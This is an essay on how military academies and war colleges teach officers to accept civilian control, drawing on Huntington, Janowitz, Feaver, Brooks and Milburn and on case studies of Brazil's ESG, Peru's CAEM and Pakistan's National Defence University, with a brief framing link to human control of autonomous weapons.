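# Teaching officers to accept civilian control, and whether human control of autonomous weapons can be taught the same way

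## What civilian control asks of officers and where they are taught it

Civilian control of the military is the rule that lawful civilian authorities decide on policy and the use of force, and that the military advises and obeys. Democracies write much of this rule into constitutions and statutes. They also teach it in the academies, staff colleges and war colleges that make up professional military education (PME), the schooling officers receive over a career. The schools hope to instil a professional norm, which is a standard of proper conduct that officers expect of one another even when no civilian is supervising them.

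An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human control, a newer and less settled rule than civilian control, requires that people still make, and can answer for, the decisions that matter in a weapon's use of force. Armed forces that want officers and engineers to follow this rule will probably teach it in the schools they already have. Whether that is sensible depends first on how well those schools have taught civilian control.

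For American officers, civilian control starts with an oath to the Constitution. Swain and Pierce (2017) point out in *The Armed Forces Officer*, a handbook from the National Defense University's press, that the Constitution gives the key powers over the military to civilians in all three branches of government. Few officers need to be told not to seize those powers. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn, in a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints for Capstone, its course for new generals and admirals, count no successful coup and no serious attempt in the country's history. They ask officers to carry out decisions that the officers believe are mistaken, which is a more ordinary demand and probably a harder one. Civilians get their authority from the voters rather than from superior wisdom, so in Feaver and Kohn's phrase they have "a right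 to be wrong". Officers owe them candour before the decision, including about options the officers dislike.

Urben (2025), in *Politicization of the Military*, holds that officers must resist unlawful orders but may not choose which lawful orders to obey according to their own view of what is good for democracy. She ties civilian control to a second norm, nonpartisanship, under which serving officers do not publicly support or oppose parties or candidates. If a military visibly sides with one party, the other party will find it hard to trust or command.

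### Why force will not do the job

A state can make most of its citizens obey because it has police, backed by soldiers, but it has no comparable force to make the soldiers obey. A second force strong enough to coerce the army would itself need controlling, and an army too weak to be dangerous would be no use against an enemy. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) gives the now-standard statement of this problem, which is that the military has to be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it, yet subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

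Civilians also usually know less about using force than the military does. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a double delegation, in which the public gives authority to a government and the government gives the military the job of using force. Civilians are still rightfully in charge, but a minister without military experience may struggle to tell a sound professional objection from an excuse.

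In March 1783, before the United States had a constitution, some officers of the Continental Army came close to open defiance at Newburgh, New York, angry that Congress had failed to pay them regularly. Urben notes that some historians consider this the closest the American military has come to a coup. Congress had no other army to send against them. George Washington defused the affair by reminding the officers of their duty to obey Congress, which worked because enough of them accepted what he said. Laws, budgets and courts martial all matter, but each depends on armed people complying, so norms and the schools that teach them also have a role.

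### Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver

The most influential account of how such a norm arises is Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington thought two pressures shape any military, a functional one from the threats a country faces and a societal one from its ideas and institutions. He believed these pressures conflicted in the Cold War United States. He feared that a liberal society suspicious of soldiers would never build the forces it needed against the Soviet Union, according to Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State*.

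Under what Samuel Huntington called "objective control", civilians decide whether, when and for what to fight, and officers have autonomy over how. Huntington argued that this autonomy lets officers develop expertise in managing violence, that the expertise makes them a profession, and that the profession stays out of politics and serves whoever lawfully holds office. Risa Brooks shows in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that the ban on politics covers party activity, public advocacy on military policy, and even an officer's own thinking about how political factors bear on a war.

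Brooks quotes Major General William Rapp, who had been commandant at both West Point and the Army War College, saying that soldiers have grown up with Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants. Feaver and Kohn report that military schools still teach it as the "normal" theory, so attentive officers take it for the approved one. Civilians mostly don't share it. In practice they draw the line between civilian and military business wherever they want at the time, and they are entitled to. An officer who has learned Huntington thoroughly may therefore conclude that a president who asks detailed questions about operations is breaking the rules. Brooks's example is the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, when General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. Ten years later, he described himself as a "technician" who needed them for his operational objectives, and the war as belonging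 to the civilians.

The theory is also circular if staying out of politics is part of what "professional" means. An officer who meddles in politics then doesn't count as a professional, so no case can count against the claim that professionalism produces obedience. Anyone testing a course needs to define the schooling and the conduct separately.

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, replied in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He argued that nuclear weapons had made it unsafe to separate political ends cleanly from military means. He wanted a "constabulary force" that was permanently ready, committed to the minimum use of force, and sought workable international relations more than victory. The word "constabulary" misleads modern readers, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* warns that Janowitz did not mean soldiers should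 become police. He wanted the officer corps tied to liberal society and its values, whereas Huntington wanted it somewhat isolated from that society.

Huntington favoured a broad general education followed by a technical phase, while Janowitz wanted teaching in political-military affairs to begin at the academy and continue at each later stage, as Suzanne Nielsen of West Point said in the Clements Center's *Panel Remarks* (2020). Nielsen and Liebert (2021) argue for Janowitz's approach in *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz’s The Professional Soldier*. They blame part of the disappointing record in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya on officers whose education did not extend to politics, though they concede that those wars went badly for many reasons. Their argument is about winning wars, not about obedience. The obvious worry about obedience is that officers taught to think politically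 may start to act politically, and the record in Afghanistan and Iraq does not settle whether they would.

Feaver's own theory gives schools a smaller role. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats the civilian leader as a principal, someone who hires another to do a job, and the military as the agent. The two want somewhat different things. The agent can work, meaning do the job as the principal wishes, or shirk, which includes foot-dragging and leaking as well as open defiance. Obedience depends on whether the agent expects civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. The principal decides how closely to watch, and according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it tends to be.

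A stripped-down version fits on one line. Let *g* be what officers gain by doing things their own way, *p* the chance that civilians find out, *q* the chance that they punish what they find, and *c* the cost of the punishment to the officer. The officer shirks when

*g* > *p* × *q* × *c*.

A norm can be included as a further deterrent, *n*, the discomfort or loss of standing among peers that comes with breaking it. The officer then shirks only when *g* > *p* × *q* × *c* + *n*. This is a simplification, not Feaver's full model. Schools affect *n*, while inspectors, auditors and the power to dismiss affect the other terms. An observer who sees only that officers obey cannot tell which term is responsible.

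Insubordinate officers are not always punished. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared two cases in which they saw little doubt of insubordination: Douglas MacArthur's during the Korean War, and Colin Powell's thwarting of Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell served out his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A general who compared the two might reasonably put *q* well below one.

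Later work has restored some of the importance of norms. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to the agency account, on the view that agents arrive with commitments of their own. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judges his 1996 critique of Huntington and Janowitz right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice, because thirty years of American experience have shown how much norms matter. Forces outside the classroom matter too. ACCORD's *Agency Theory* summarises Michael Desch's 1999 thesis that civilian control is weakest when the external threat is lowest. If Desch is right, officers' conduct could worsen for a decade even if their schools taught the same things throughout.

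### The ladder of schools

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Officer Professional Military Education Policy* (2024) sets out five levels of schooling for American officers. It was still on their *Instructions* page in January 2026, though American military schools have changed further during the year. The policy defines the levels by rank and gives no ages, so the ages below are approximate. The lengths of the first two levels and the last are also approximate.

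| Level | Who attends | Rough age | Usual length | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commissioning: academy, officer training corps at a university, officer candidate school | Cadets and candidates | 18 to 22, some older | Four years at an academy or alongside a degree; two to three months at a candidate school | Basic awareness of the armed services |
| Primary | Lieutenants and captains | 22 to 30 | Weeks to several months | Specialist skills and tactics within one service |
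| Intermediate: staff college | Majors | Early to mid thirties | Ten months in residence | Operations and campaigns |
| Senior: war college | Lieutenant colonels and colonels | About 40 to 45 | Ten months in residence | Military strategy, mostly across services |
| General and flag officer, including Capstone | Brigadier generals and above | Late forties onward | Weeks | Executive leadership with other agencies and allies |

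(The ranks are those of the army and air force; naval officers attend at the equivalent grades.)

Teaching at the upper levels happens mostly in small seminars. The policy allows at most four students per faculty member at a staff college and 3.5 at a war college. It also limits officers of the service that runs a war college to 60 per cent of the students there. The rest come from the other services, civilian agencies and foreign forces.

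Civilian control is not among the six subjects that federal law requires in every joint programme (one that teaches the services to work together). Those subjects include joint doctrine, joint planning and "operational contract support". The closest match in the policy is a learning area called the profession of arms, which describes officers as sworn to the Constitution and bound by professional ethics, norms and laws. The first priority of the schools' leaders is to produce officers who can fight wars jointly. This does not prove that colleges neglect civilian control, and the Capstone reader's questions about what to do with orders that are legal but unwise are evidence that at least one course covers it. But a college could meet the written subject requirements while giving civilian control very little time.

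Australia educates its officers in stages similar to those in the United States. Cadets take a degree at the Australian Defence Force Academy, army officers train at the Royal Military College, Duntroon, and majors and colonels later study at the Australian War College in Canberra. All three services share that college, whereas the American army, navy, air force and marines each run their own staff and war colleges. Civilian control is also simpler in Australia. Urben describes American officers as serving a principal divided among the branches of government, and a president and a Congress can want incompatible things. Australian ministers sit in parliament and need its confidence, so officers there are much less likely to face such conflicting demands.

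The Australian army's past also differs, so a lesson about keeping soldiers close to civilians means something different there. According to an essay on Janowitz from the Australian Army Research Centre, Australian soldiers were traditionally amateurs, civilians who were trained quickly and served for a time. Since Vietnam the army has become professional and, the essay suggests, has arguably drifted away from society.

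### From course to conduct

Schooling could affect officers in three ways. It can teach them what the Constitution says, who may give an order, and which orders are unlawful. It can change their beliefs, such as the view that generals should have the last word on troop numbers. It can also build habits and ties through months of arguing with people from other services and civilian agencies. American policy counts on this third effect, at least between services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe "acculturation" among students of different services as a key part of the preparation at the ten-week Joint and Combined Warfighting School. An exam can test officers' knowledge, but it is a poor measure of their beliefs and cannot show whether a colonel will call a former classmate at the State Department before a dispute reaches the newspapers.

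Socialisation is the process of coming to hold an organisation's norms, and most people have it in mind when they credit a military school with an officer's good conduct. The rival explanation is selection, a difference that existed before the schooling because of who applied, who got in and who stayed. Janowitz considered both early on. His short book for the Russell Sage Foundation covered recruitment, selection and training, and career development under the single heading of assimilation to military roles.

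The American military deliberately selects the officers it sends to war college. Under the policy, the services are to assign their best talent to joint education, and officers with the highest potential to become warfighting generals should attend a ten-month war college in residence. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force updates officer developmental education policy* (2025), senior raters in the air force nominate candidates for the senior courses, and the service planned to send more "top-rate" officers to its own Air University from the 2025–26 academic year. If war college graduates respect civilian authority more than other colonels do, the college may have taught them to, or the people who selected them may have preferred officers who already did.

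The belief that military schools secure civilian control is really a chain of four claims:

1. Instructors actually teach the norm in the course.
2. The officer's belief changes because of it.
3. The changed belief lasts.
4. The belief governs the officer's conduct under pressure.

The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because Urben finds that military leaders overestimate how much formal teaching of nonpartisanship takes place. She calls this teaching episodic and often limited to the service academies and to officers' selection for general or admiral. On the second, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022) observed in *What Makes a Military Professional?* that scholars knew relatively little about how deeply officers internalise professional norms, so they surveyed West Point cadets. The third has to hold over decades, since a cadet who hears the lesson at 20 may be close to 50 before a president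 gives an order that tests it, with wars, promotions and several changes of government in between.

Losses compound along such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five officers get through each of four links. The course then works for only about two in five, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.41. Good conduct also doesn't prove that the course worked. An officer who carries out an unwelcome order may have learned the norm from the course, may have held it beforehand, or may simply expect to lose the job for refusing.

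## Breaking the norm into beliefs and acts that can be checked

"Accepts civilian control" is too vague to test, because an officer can accept one part of the norm and reject another. A colonel might carry out every order promptly and still believe that presidents should do what generals advise. The norm has at least six parts, and for each one an evaluator has to check whether officers believe it and whether they act on it.

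### Six parts of the norm

Officers should advise but not insist. A general follows this rule by setting out several workable options, including ones the general dislikes. Brooks describes an apparent breach during the 2009 Afghanistan review. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, drew up a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 extra troops, along lines Vice President Biden favoured. By one account, the chairman, Admiral Michael Mullen, stopped it from leaving the Pentagon. Mullen's testimony to Congress at about the same time, that he supported a properly resourced counterinsurgency campaign, is harder to judge. Congress is entitled to candid answers, but this one made it harder for the president to choose anything else. Brooks thinks Mullen could have replied that the review was still under way.

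The rule that civilians have the right to be wrong is mostly a belief, and it shows in conduct only after an officer has lost an argument. An officer who then carries out the decision follows the rule, while one who threatens to resign unless the president backs down breaks it. In 1997 the air force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, asked to retire a year early because he disagreed with the defense secretary. He didn't campaign against the decision, but when a service chief leaves early, people are almost certain to learn why.

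Officers must carry out lawful orders fully, which rules out "slow-rolling", military slang for delaying an order until it no longer matters. A commander who argues against a withdrawal and then completes it on schedule has followed the norm. James Jeffrey, Donald Trump's envoy for Syria, later spoke of "playing shell games" to hide from the country's leaders how many troops were there. Schake (2021), a defence scholar, considers that a serious violation if the military did it. It is harder to judge a commander who asks for written clarification and a legal review before moving. The paperwork looks much the same whether the commander is being diligent or stalling, though a week's delay may be diligence and two months' probably isn't.

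Officers refuse unlawful orders. An officer ordered to torture a prisoner follows this rule by refusing and breaks it by obeying, even if he later cites the order as a defense. *Breaking Ranks* (Milburn, 2010) discusses a harder case, Guantánamo. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2006 that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protected the detainees, which meant the government had been violating the conventions for over four years. An officer serving there in 2003 did not have that ruling to rely on, and Milburn, then a Marine lieutenant colonel, does not claim that the violation should have been obvious.

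Serving officers stay out of party politics. General George Marshall did not vote while in uniform. Urben recounts that when people asked about his politics, he said that his father was a Democrat, his mother was a Republican and he was an Episcopalian. An air force major general broke the norm in the 1990s by calling President Clinton "pot-smoking" and "womanizing" in a speech to a military audience, and received a reprimand. The case of the two Marines who stood behind President Biden during a 2022 speech about threats to democracy is less clear. The White House had put them there deliberately. Both parties use the military in this way, as Dunlap (2023) points out, and former generals gave partisan speeches at both conventions in 2016.

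Finally, the military does not judge who may govern. Officers follow this rule by serving whichever winner the courts and Congress recognise, and break it by withholding obedience because they privately think the election was stolen. It is a much milder breach to believe that a defense secretary who never served in the military doesn't merit respect. The hardest case is when two people claim the presidency and no court has ruled. Officers must then obey one of them or do nothing, and either choice helps one side.

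### Where the parts collide

In a norm conflict, obeying one taught norm means breaking another. The Marines who stood behind President Biden during his speech obeyed a lawful order, but doing so made their service look partisan. A junior Marine given such an order has no good option, so a class would do better to discuss what a general should say when the White House asks for Marines at such a speech.

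Generals face a similar conflict when a politician claims the troops as supporters. Objecting draws them into a partisan dispute, but keeping quiet may look like agreement. Schake, whom Urben quotes, advises them to "hide behind the suits", meaning that civilian officials should answer instead. Urben worries that those officials are now either part of the problem or failing to stop it.

Sometimes civilians disagree with each other. In 2019 Alexander Vindman, an army lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, obeyed a subpoena from Congress, although some officials read a White House letter as strong guidance not to. According to Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?*, Vindman said the president never directly ordered him to stay away, and that he would have let the courts decide if the president had. Going to court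 is a good answer when there is time, because it returns the dispute to civilians.

The army's own doctrine adds to the confusion. For *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, Braver (2026) spent six months observing a military college and interviewed people who write doctrine. He found that officers often repeated a phrase from army doctrine saying they should "reject" an order that is "illegal, unethical or immoral". An officer who takes this literally cannot also promise to carry out every lawful order.

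### A lawful order that damages democracy

Suppose protests break out a month before an election. The president orders a general to post troops in six cities, all run by the opposing party, until after the vote. Government lawyers approve the order and a federal court declines to block it. The general thinks that the police could handle the protests, and that the troops will frighten some voters and make the army look like the president's personal force.

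A general who strictly followed Huntington would tell the president how many troops the job needs, what training they lack and which other missions would suffer. The general would not mention the election, because that is the politicians' business, and would then obey. Huntington wrote that when an officer receives a legal order, "he does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly". He did allow disobedience when a statesman orders something militarily absurd that has no political implications, so his general would have stronger grounds for refusing a foolish order about tank formations than for refusing this one.

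Janowitz did not say how an officer should respond to such an order, so we have to infer his answer. He wanted officers who understood politics, stayed nonpartisan and used as little force as possible. A general who followed his views would probably raise the election with the president in private, and suggest a smaller deployment or one that applied the same test to cities run by either party. If the president still insisted, the general would obey, set tight limits on the use of force, and answer truthfully if Congress asked.

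Milburn defends moral discretion, the view that officers may sometimes refuse a lawful order on ethical grounds. He thinks the general should ask whether the order is likely to cause harm to the nation, the military or subordinates that its benefits do not clearly outweigh. If so, the general should dispute it, perhaps by asking to see the president or the Senate Armed Services Committee. If that fails, the general should refuse openly, or resign and say why. Braver would allow refusal only when an order is "illegal or manifestly unethical", and would require the officer to report the refusal at once and risk punishment. Since a court has let this deployment proceed and the protests are real, a general who followed Braver's rule might well obey.

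A test that recorded only whether an officer would obey or refuse an order would score the Huntingtonian and the Janowitzian the same, although they would give the president very different advice. It would also group Milburn's open refuser with an officer who quietly delays carrying out the order, which Milburn condemns. An evaluator therefore also has to ask what the officer would say, to whom, and how openly.

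### Moral discretion and resignation

Milburn begins with the oath. Enlisted soldiers promise to obey the officers above them, whereas officers promise only to support and defend the Constitution, and no service lists obedience among its core values. He adds that Congress is often passive and that the courts may act only after much of the harm is done. The obvious reply is that the Constitution puts civilians in charge, so an oath to support it includes accepting their decisions.

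The greater difficulty is that Milburn's test covers so many cases. He suggests that commanders would have been justified in refusing the American decision to disband Iraq's security forces in May 2003, if it was a bad policy with predictable consequences. But many bad policies have predictable consequences, and if officers may refuse all of them, civilians have no right to be wrong. Milburn answers that generals like being generals and would choose their causes carefully. That is a reason to expect few refusals, but it doesn't make those refusals correct. Just Security warns that a general who doubts an election was legitimate could claim the same permission.

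Urben opposes refusing "lawful but awful" orders because refusal draws the military further into political fights and weakens civilian control. Her position also has a drawback, since in the example above, nobody in uniform stops the deployment if the courts and Congress do nothing. She thinks civilian institutions have to stop such deployments themselves.

Milburn is more persuasive on slow-rolling. He wrote while the ban on openly gay troops was still in force, and he imagined a service chief deliberately delaying an order to lift it. That chief could give the same excuse as one who delayed a truly terrible order. Open dissent at least lets other people judge whether the dissenter is right.

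Resignation divides people who otherwise agree. Milburn wants it to be public, since a silent departure is unlikely to change the decision. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) likewise argues that resigning, unlike early retirement, can shape future policy. The historian Richard Kohn objects to that influence, arguing that a general who resigns in protest has stopped advising and started trying to make policy. Brooks explains that if a public resignation stirs up opposition, it becomes politically harder for the president to go ahead. One compromise permits only a quiet resignation, as a last resort when an order needlessly threatens lives, though Fogleman's case shows how hard it is to keep a resignation quiet. Presidents might also respond to resignations by choosing advisers for their loyalty.

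There is little American evidence to settle any of this. According to The Strategy Bridge, no serving general or admiral resigned on principle in the twenty years before 2020.

### Brooks's case against separate spheres

In "Paradoxes of Professionalism", Brooks argues that Huntington's separation of military from political business produces three results he did not want. Officers who are sure they are apolitical fail to notice when they act politically. Civilians keep their formal authority but lose practical control. And the military wins battles without achieving what the war was for. Her argument about control has four premises and a conclusion:

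1. Civilian control takes more than obedience, because civilians also need to make military force serve their aims.
2. Civilians often can't settle their aims until they know what the military can do and at what cost.
3. Officers who learn separate spheres expect to receive the aims first, and regard civilian questions about operations as trespassing.
4. Civilians who accept the same theory ask fewer questions.
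5. Officers can therefore obey every order while civilians lose control of the war.

The second premise has good support. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2015 that elected officials naturally ask for options and work back to objectives, whereas the military does the opposite. Brooks supports the fourth premise by citing Trump's first term, when he gave commanders much more freedom over operations. In 2019 the command in Afghanistan also stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. It is less clear that Huntington's theory caused this, and Brooks acknowledges that Trump may simply have wanted to please the military.

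The best reply is that the generals of 2009 broke Huntington's rules. Huntington forbade public advocacy, yet General David Petraeus made the case for a larger campaign to a newspaper columnist, and someone on McChrystal's staff leaked his assessment. Officers who followed Huntington more strictly would have kept quiet. Brooks also concedes that most organisations resent outside interference, so officers might resist questions whatever theory they had learned. Coletta and Crosbie (2021), in *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together*, argue that separation best preserves frank expert advice whichever party governs. Civilians also don't have to accept separation. Kasurak (2020), in *Huntington in Canada*, finds that Canada's forces have argued for their own sphere since 1963 and that political leaders have largely ignored them.

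This reply covers the leaks and interviews but not the option that reportedly never left the Pentagon, because an admiral can withhold a plan without saying anything in public, while sincerely believing that judging military plans is the military's job. A course can keep Huntington's ban on party politics and drop the idea that operations are for officers to decide.

An evaluator should also keep the word "Huntingtonian" out of any questionnaire. Just Security uses it for officers who believe in moral discretion, while Milburn uses it for the doctrine that forbids such discretion. Huntington wrote passages that support each reading.

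### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002), parts of which National Defense University assigns in its Capstone course, argues that civilians should question the military closely. Cohen calls the right relationship an "unequal dialogue". Both sides speak frankly, but the civilians decide, and they may question how the military is fighting as well as why.

The 2009 review shows why such questions matter. McChrystal's report used the word "defeat" fourteen times about the Taliban. When officials asked him in October what he meant, he said he meant "degrade". They asked whether this easier goal would need fewer troops, and he said he still needed 40,000. If the officials had left operations to the general, they would not have learned how loose the goal was. Senior officers also disagree with one another, as Cartwright and Mullen did, and a president who asks no questions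 will usually get only the most senior officer's view.

Milburn objects that Cohen drew his theory from four exceptional statesmen, including Lincoln and Churchill, and that less able leaders need officers who will check them. A poor minister may waste a commander's time with poor questions, but the authority to ask them comes from the office rather than from talent, and a poor minister who asks nothing is hardly safer. Officers at a staff college can practise answering naive or hostile questions about a plan without treating them as an insult.

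### A list for designing and evaluating courses

The statements in the second column can go into a questionnaire or an interview. An evaluator can look for the acts in exercises and service records, but should count only officers who had a real chance to break the rule. The hard cases are for discussion, and a school should decide whether it has an official answer before it marks what officers say.

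| Component | Belief to ask about | Act that keeps it | Act that breaks it | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise, don't insist | "Civilians may question any part of a military plan." | Presents options the officer dislikes and answers questions about them | Withholds an option or leaks to force a choice | Congress asks for an opinion while the president is still deciding |
| The right to be wrong | "Civilians may reject sound military advice." | Gets on with the job after losing the argument | Threatens to resign unless the decision changes | Early retirement over a disagreement, without public comment |
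| Carry out lawful orders fully | "An officer who thinks a lawful order unwise should still carry it out promptly." | Completes a withdrawal on schedule after opposing it | Slow-rolls the order or misreports progress | Repeated requests for clarification or legal review |
| Refuse unlawful orders | "An order from a superior does not excuse a crime." | Refuses to torture a prisoner and reports the order | Carries out the torture and pleads orders | Government lawyers approve a practice that a court later finds unlawful |
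| Stay out of party politics | "Serving officers should not publicly back a party or candidate." | Declines to discuss party preferences in public | Insults a president in a speech to troops | An order to stand behind a politician at a partisan speech |
| Don't judge who may govern | "Officers owe the lawful winner obedience even if they think the winner unfit." | Serves the winner whom courts and Congress recognise | Withholds obedience over a private belief about the election | Two people claim the presidency and no court has ruled |

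## Finding out what a defence college really teaches

Once a school has decided which beliefs and acts it wants from officers, an evaluator can check whether its courses teach them. More schooling doesn't guarantee obedience. France had one of the world's most extensive systems for educating officers when its army brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958, and Brazil had the most professional military in Latin America when that military overthrew an elected government in 1964. Chisholm (2018) uses the two cases in *Counterinsurgency, Military Education, and the Erosion of Apolitical Professionalism* to argue that officers' subordination depends on what their schools teach.

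### Auditing a course

The easiest way to start finding out what a defence college teaches is to count the hours it gives each subject. Pakistan's National Defence University (NDU) is the country's highest war college, and no officer can become a general without graduating from it or from a foreign equivalent. The political scientist Aqil Shah (2014), in *The Army and Democracy*, went through its 2012–13 curriculum and found that two of the 987 contact hours were on the constitution. These two hours were a single lecture by a civilian lawyer, and one of its four parts was on the role of the armed forces. If the lawyer divided the time equally, that part took half an hour, or about 0.05 per cent of the course. Another part concerned the constitution's "suitability and inadequacies in forging national integration", so even in this lecture officers were partly invited to judge the document they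 were supposed to obey.

The threats a course names matter as much as the hours. An officer who studies foreign armies has no professional reason to run the health service. But one Pakistani officer defined national security to include economic growth and living standards, and by that definition a government that manages the economy badly is a security threat. An auditor should also find out who chose the threats. According to *Binding militaries to democratic concepts* (2025), civilian leaders in Brazil still rely on the military to assess threats, and the military has concentrated on internal enemies.

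Shah says in The Friday Times' *The military still has de facto veto over the country* that the NDU screens the civilian experts it invites, so a long list of civilian lecturers is not enough to reassure an auditor. The auditor should also ask who issues the invitations and whether any recent speaker has criticised the military in front of the students.

Student papers show what a college rewards. The auditor should compare the papers that win prizes or get published with the rest, and check whether any winner defended civilian authority in an awkward case. NDU students chose their topics from a preapproved list, and Shah found that their diagnoses and recommendations were remarkably similar every year. He considers this evidence of strong socialisation, but it could also be prudence, since a brigadier who hopes for promotion has good reason to write what examiners want. The papers are good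 evidence of the college's line but weaker evidence of what the students believed. Shah concedes that they don't systematically represent the army's views, though at least nine of the brigadiers whose writing he read later held top command or staff posts.

The auditor also needs to know what job the college says it prepares people for. The NDU trained officers for "assignments at the national policy planning level", which could mean advising a minister or doing the minister's work. Recent graduates can say which one their instructors meant.

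Researchers who can't see a college's files may be able to interview its foreign students. In *The Quetta Experience*, Smith (2018) studied Pakistan's army staff college mainly by interviewing American officers who attended between 1977 and 2014. They heard classroom remarks that no syllabus records, although their hosts may have been more careful around them. Military journals are another source, and the only practical one for older periods. *Latin American military-civilian relations* uses officers' essays to reconstruct how South American armies thought early in the Cold War. Editors choose what journals print, so these essays have the same weakness as the NDU papers. Any audit also goes out of date when a government orders a new curriculum, as the United States did in 2026.

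### Brazil and the new professionalism

Brazil's Escola Superior de Guerra (ESG), or Higher War College, opened in 1949, modelled on the American National War College. It taught national security as a problem for rational management and social science. *CAEM (Peru) e ESG (Brasil)* (Pereira da Silva, 2020) reviews decades of argument about the college's doctrine. The American political scientist Alfred Stepan understood the doctrine as a plan to maximise economic output and minimise internal conflict, which required a "strong government". Civilians also took part in the college, and René Dreifuss, one of the scholars in the review, regarded it as a place where officers and business technocrats shared ideas.

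In *The Military in Politics* (1971), Stepan examined the Brazilian military before and after the 1964 coup, and in a 1973 article he used Brazil and Peru to challenge Huntington. In Huntington's account, officers prepare for foreign wars, and getting better at that gives them no reason to enter politics. Stepan thought that preparing for war against revolutionaries at home has the opposite effect. Officers have to learn why people rebel, so they study land ownership, wages and political parties. As they become experts in these subjects, they start to regard them as military business and to judge how well the government handles them. Stepan called this the "new professionalism", under which better training expands the military's political role.

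The argument also deals with the circularity in Huntington's theory. As *Origins of the "New Professionalism" of the Brazilian Military* (1979) explains, Stepan concluded that Brazil's officers were following a different definition of their profession rather than falling short of Huntington's standard.

Chisholm thinks much of the new definition came from France. French officers fighting in Indochina and Algeria developed a theory of *guerre révolutionnaire* (revolutionary war), which treated those wars as a total ideological struggle. Brazil's army had long-standing ties with the French, and in the late 1950s, when Brazilian officers were most worried about subversion, the United States had not yet developed a doctrine for countering it. Historians have mostly overlooked the French influence, partly because the ESG's bibliographies are full of American authors, and an auditor who counted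 the names on the reading list would have overlooked it too.

Chisholm believes that this doctrine guided the military's decision to seize power in 1964. Other scholars doubt that the college was so important, and *Professional ideology and military activism in Brasil* (1985) criticises Stepan's thesis on this point. Brazil's military had claimed a right to intervene in politics since it overthrew the emperor in 1889, sixty years before the ESG opened. The historian Francisco Ferraz, whom Pereira da Silva also reviews, traces part of the college's thinking to Brazilian authoritarian writers of the 1920s and 1930s. So the ESG did not create the ambition to intervene. But 1964 was the first time that Brazil's military tried to govern as an institution for the long term, and the college is a more plausible cause of that, because it had given officers a programme for staying in power, even if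 they might have removed the president without it.

### Peru's reformers

Peru founded its Centro de Altos Estudios Militares (CAEM), or Centre for Higher Military Studies, in 1950. Its first director, General José del Carmen Marín, thought the Peruvian state failed to plan for national development, partly because it knew so little about the country's interior. The college taught a doctrine of "integral security" which used many of the concepts taught at Brazil's ESG, including national objectives and planning, but reached quite different conclusions. In a 1972 comparison, Víctor Villanueva described the ESG as close to Brazil's elites and friendly to the United States, while CAEM kept its distance from the oligarchy and favoured social reform.

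Peru's armed forces took power in 1962 and again in 1968. The second military government pursued agrarian reform and economic nationalism, a programme unlike that of Brazil's generals. An auditor who looked only for right-wing or left-wing bias would miss the idea the two colleges shared, that planning the nation's development is a military task.

CAEM's link to the coups is looser than the ESG's. Stepan himself concluded that CAEM had built some consensus among officers but had not organised the group that took over in 1968. Mario Monteforte Toledo, a political scientist, thought CAEM had contributed indirectly, by making officers more questioning. He also reported that many officers in the new government thought their revolution had moved to the left of the college.

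The officers of 1968 had other reasons to act. Einaudi's *Revolution from Within* (1971) analyses how the guerrilla campaigns of 1965–66 and disputes with American oil companies influenced their decision. Contempt for politicians was older than the college. According to Masterson's *The Peruvian Armed Forces in Transition, 1939-1963*, junior officers felt it before 1950, after years in which civilian and military factions had fought over the armed forces.

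### Pakistan's guardians

The NDU's main course under General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in October 1999, lasted 44 weeks and took about seventy students a year. About 40 per cent were Pakistani brigadiers, 20 per cent Pakistani civil servants, and the rest officers from friendly countries. Shah read the syllabus, a sample of research papers and the university's journal for 2000 to 2007, and interviewed officers. The students wrote about corruption, health care, privatisation and poverty. They studied Turkey's National Security Council, which gave generals a formal role in government, and considered whether the army-led nation building of Indonesia or Burma would suit Pakistan.

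Musharraf explained his coup as a choice between saving the nation's body and saving one limb, the constitution. Officers writing in the army's *Green Book 2000* adopted the metaphor, and one major general compared the army to a surgeon who may have to amputate. Few of them wanted permanent military rule, which they feared would damage discipline and readiness for war with India. They preferred what Shah calls tutelage, in which the military supervises elected politicians and steps in when it decides they have failed.

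Student officers often recommended educational qualifications for politicians, and in 2002 Musharraf decreed that candidates for parliament needed a bachelor's degree. Shah says the regime appeared to have acted on the recommendations. The influence could also have gone the other way, because students writing on approved topics under a military ruler may have guessed what he wanted to hear.

The two courses that Shah describes cannot explain why Pakistan's army first took power in 1958, because they date from 1972. One former chief of general staff said that the "concept of takeover to improve the country" was already in the army's DNA by 1958. Shah traces this belief to the decade after independence and does not claim that the NDU invented it. Papers written from 2000 onwards cannot show why the army acted in 1999 either. They are better evidence that the college passes the belief on. About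 five years after the return to civilian rule, the 2012–13 syllabus had a single lecture on the constitution. In writings from the same period, one officer proposed filling up to half of parliament with technocrats.

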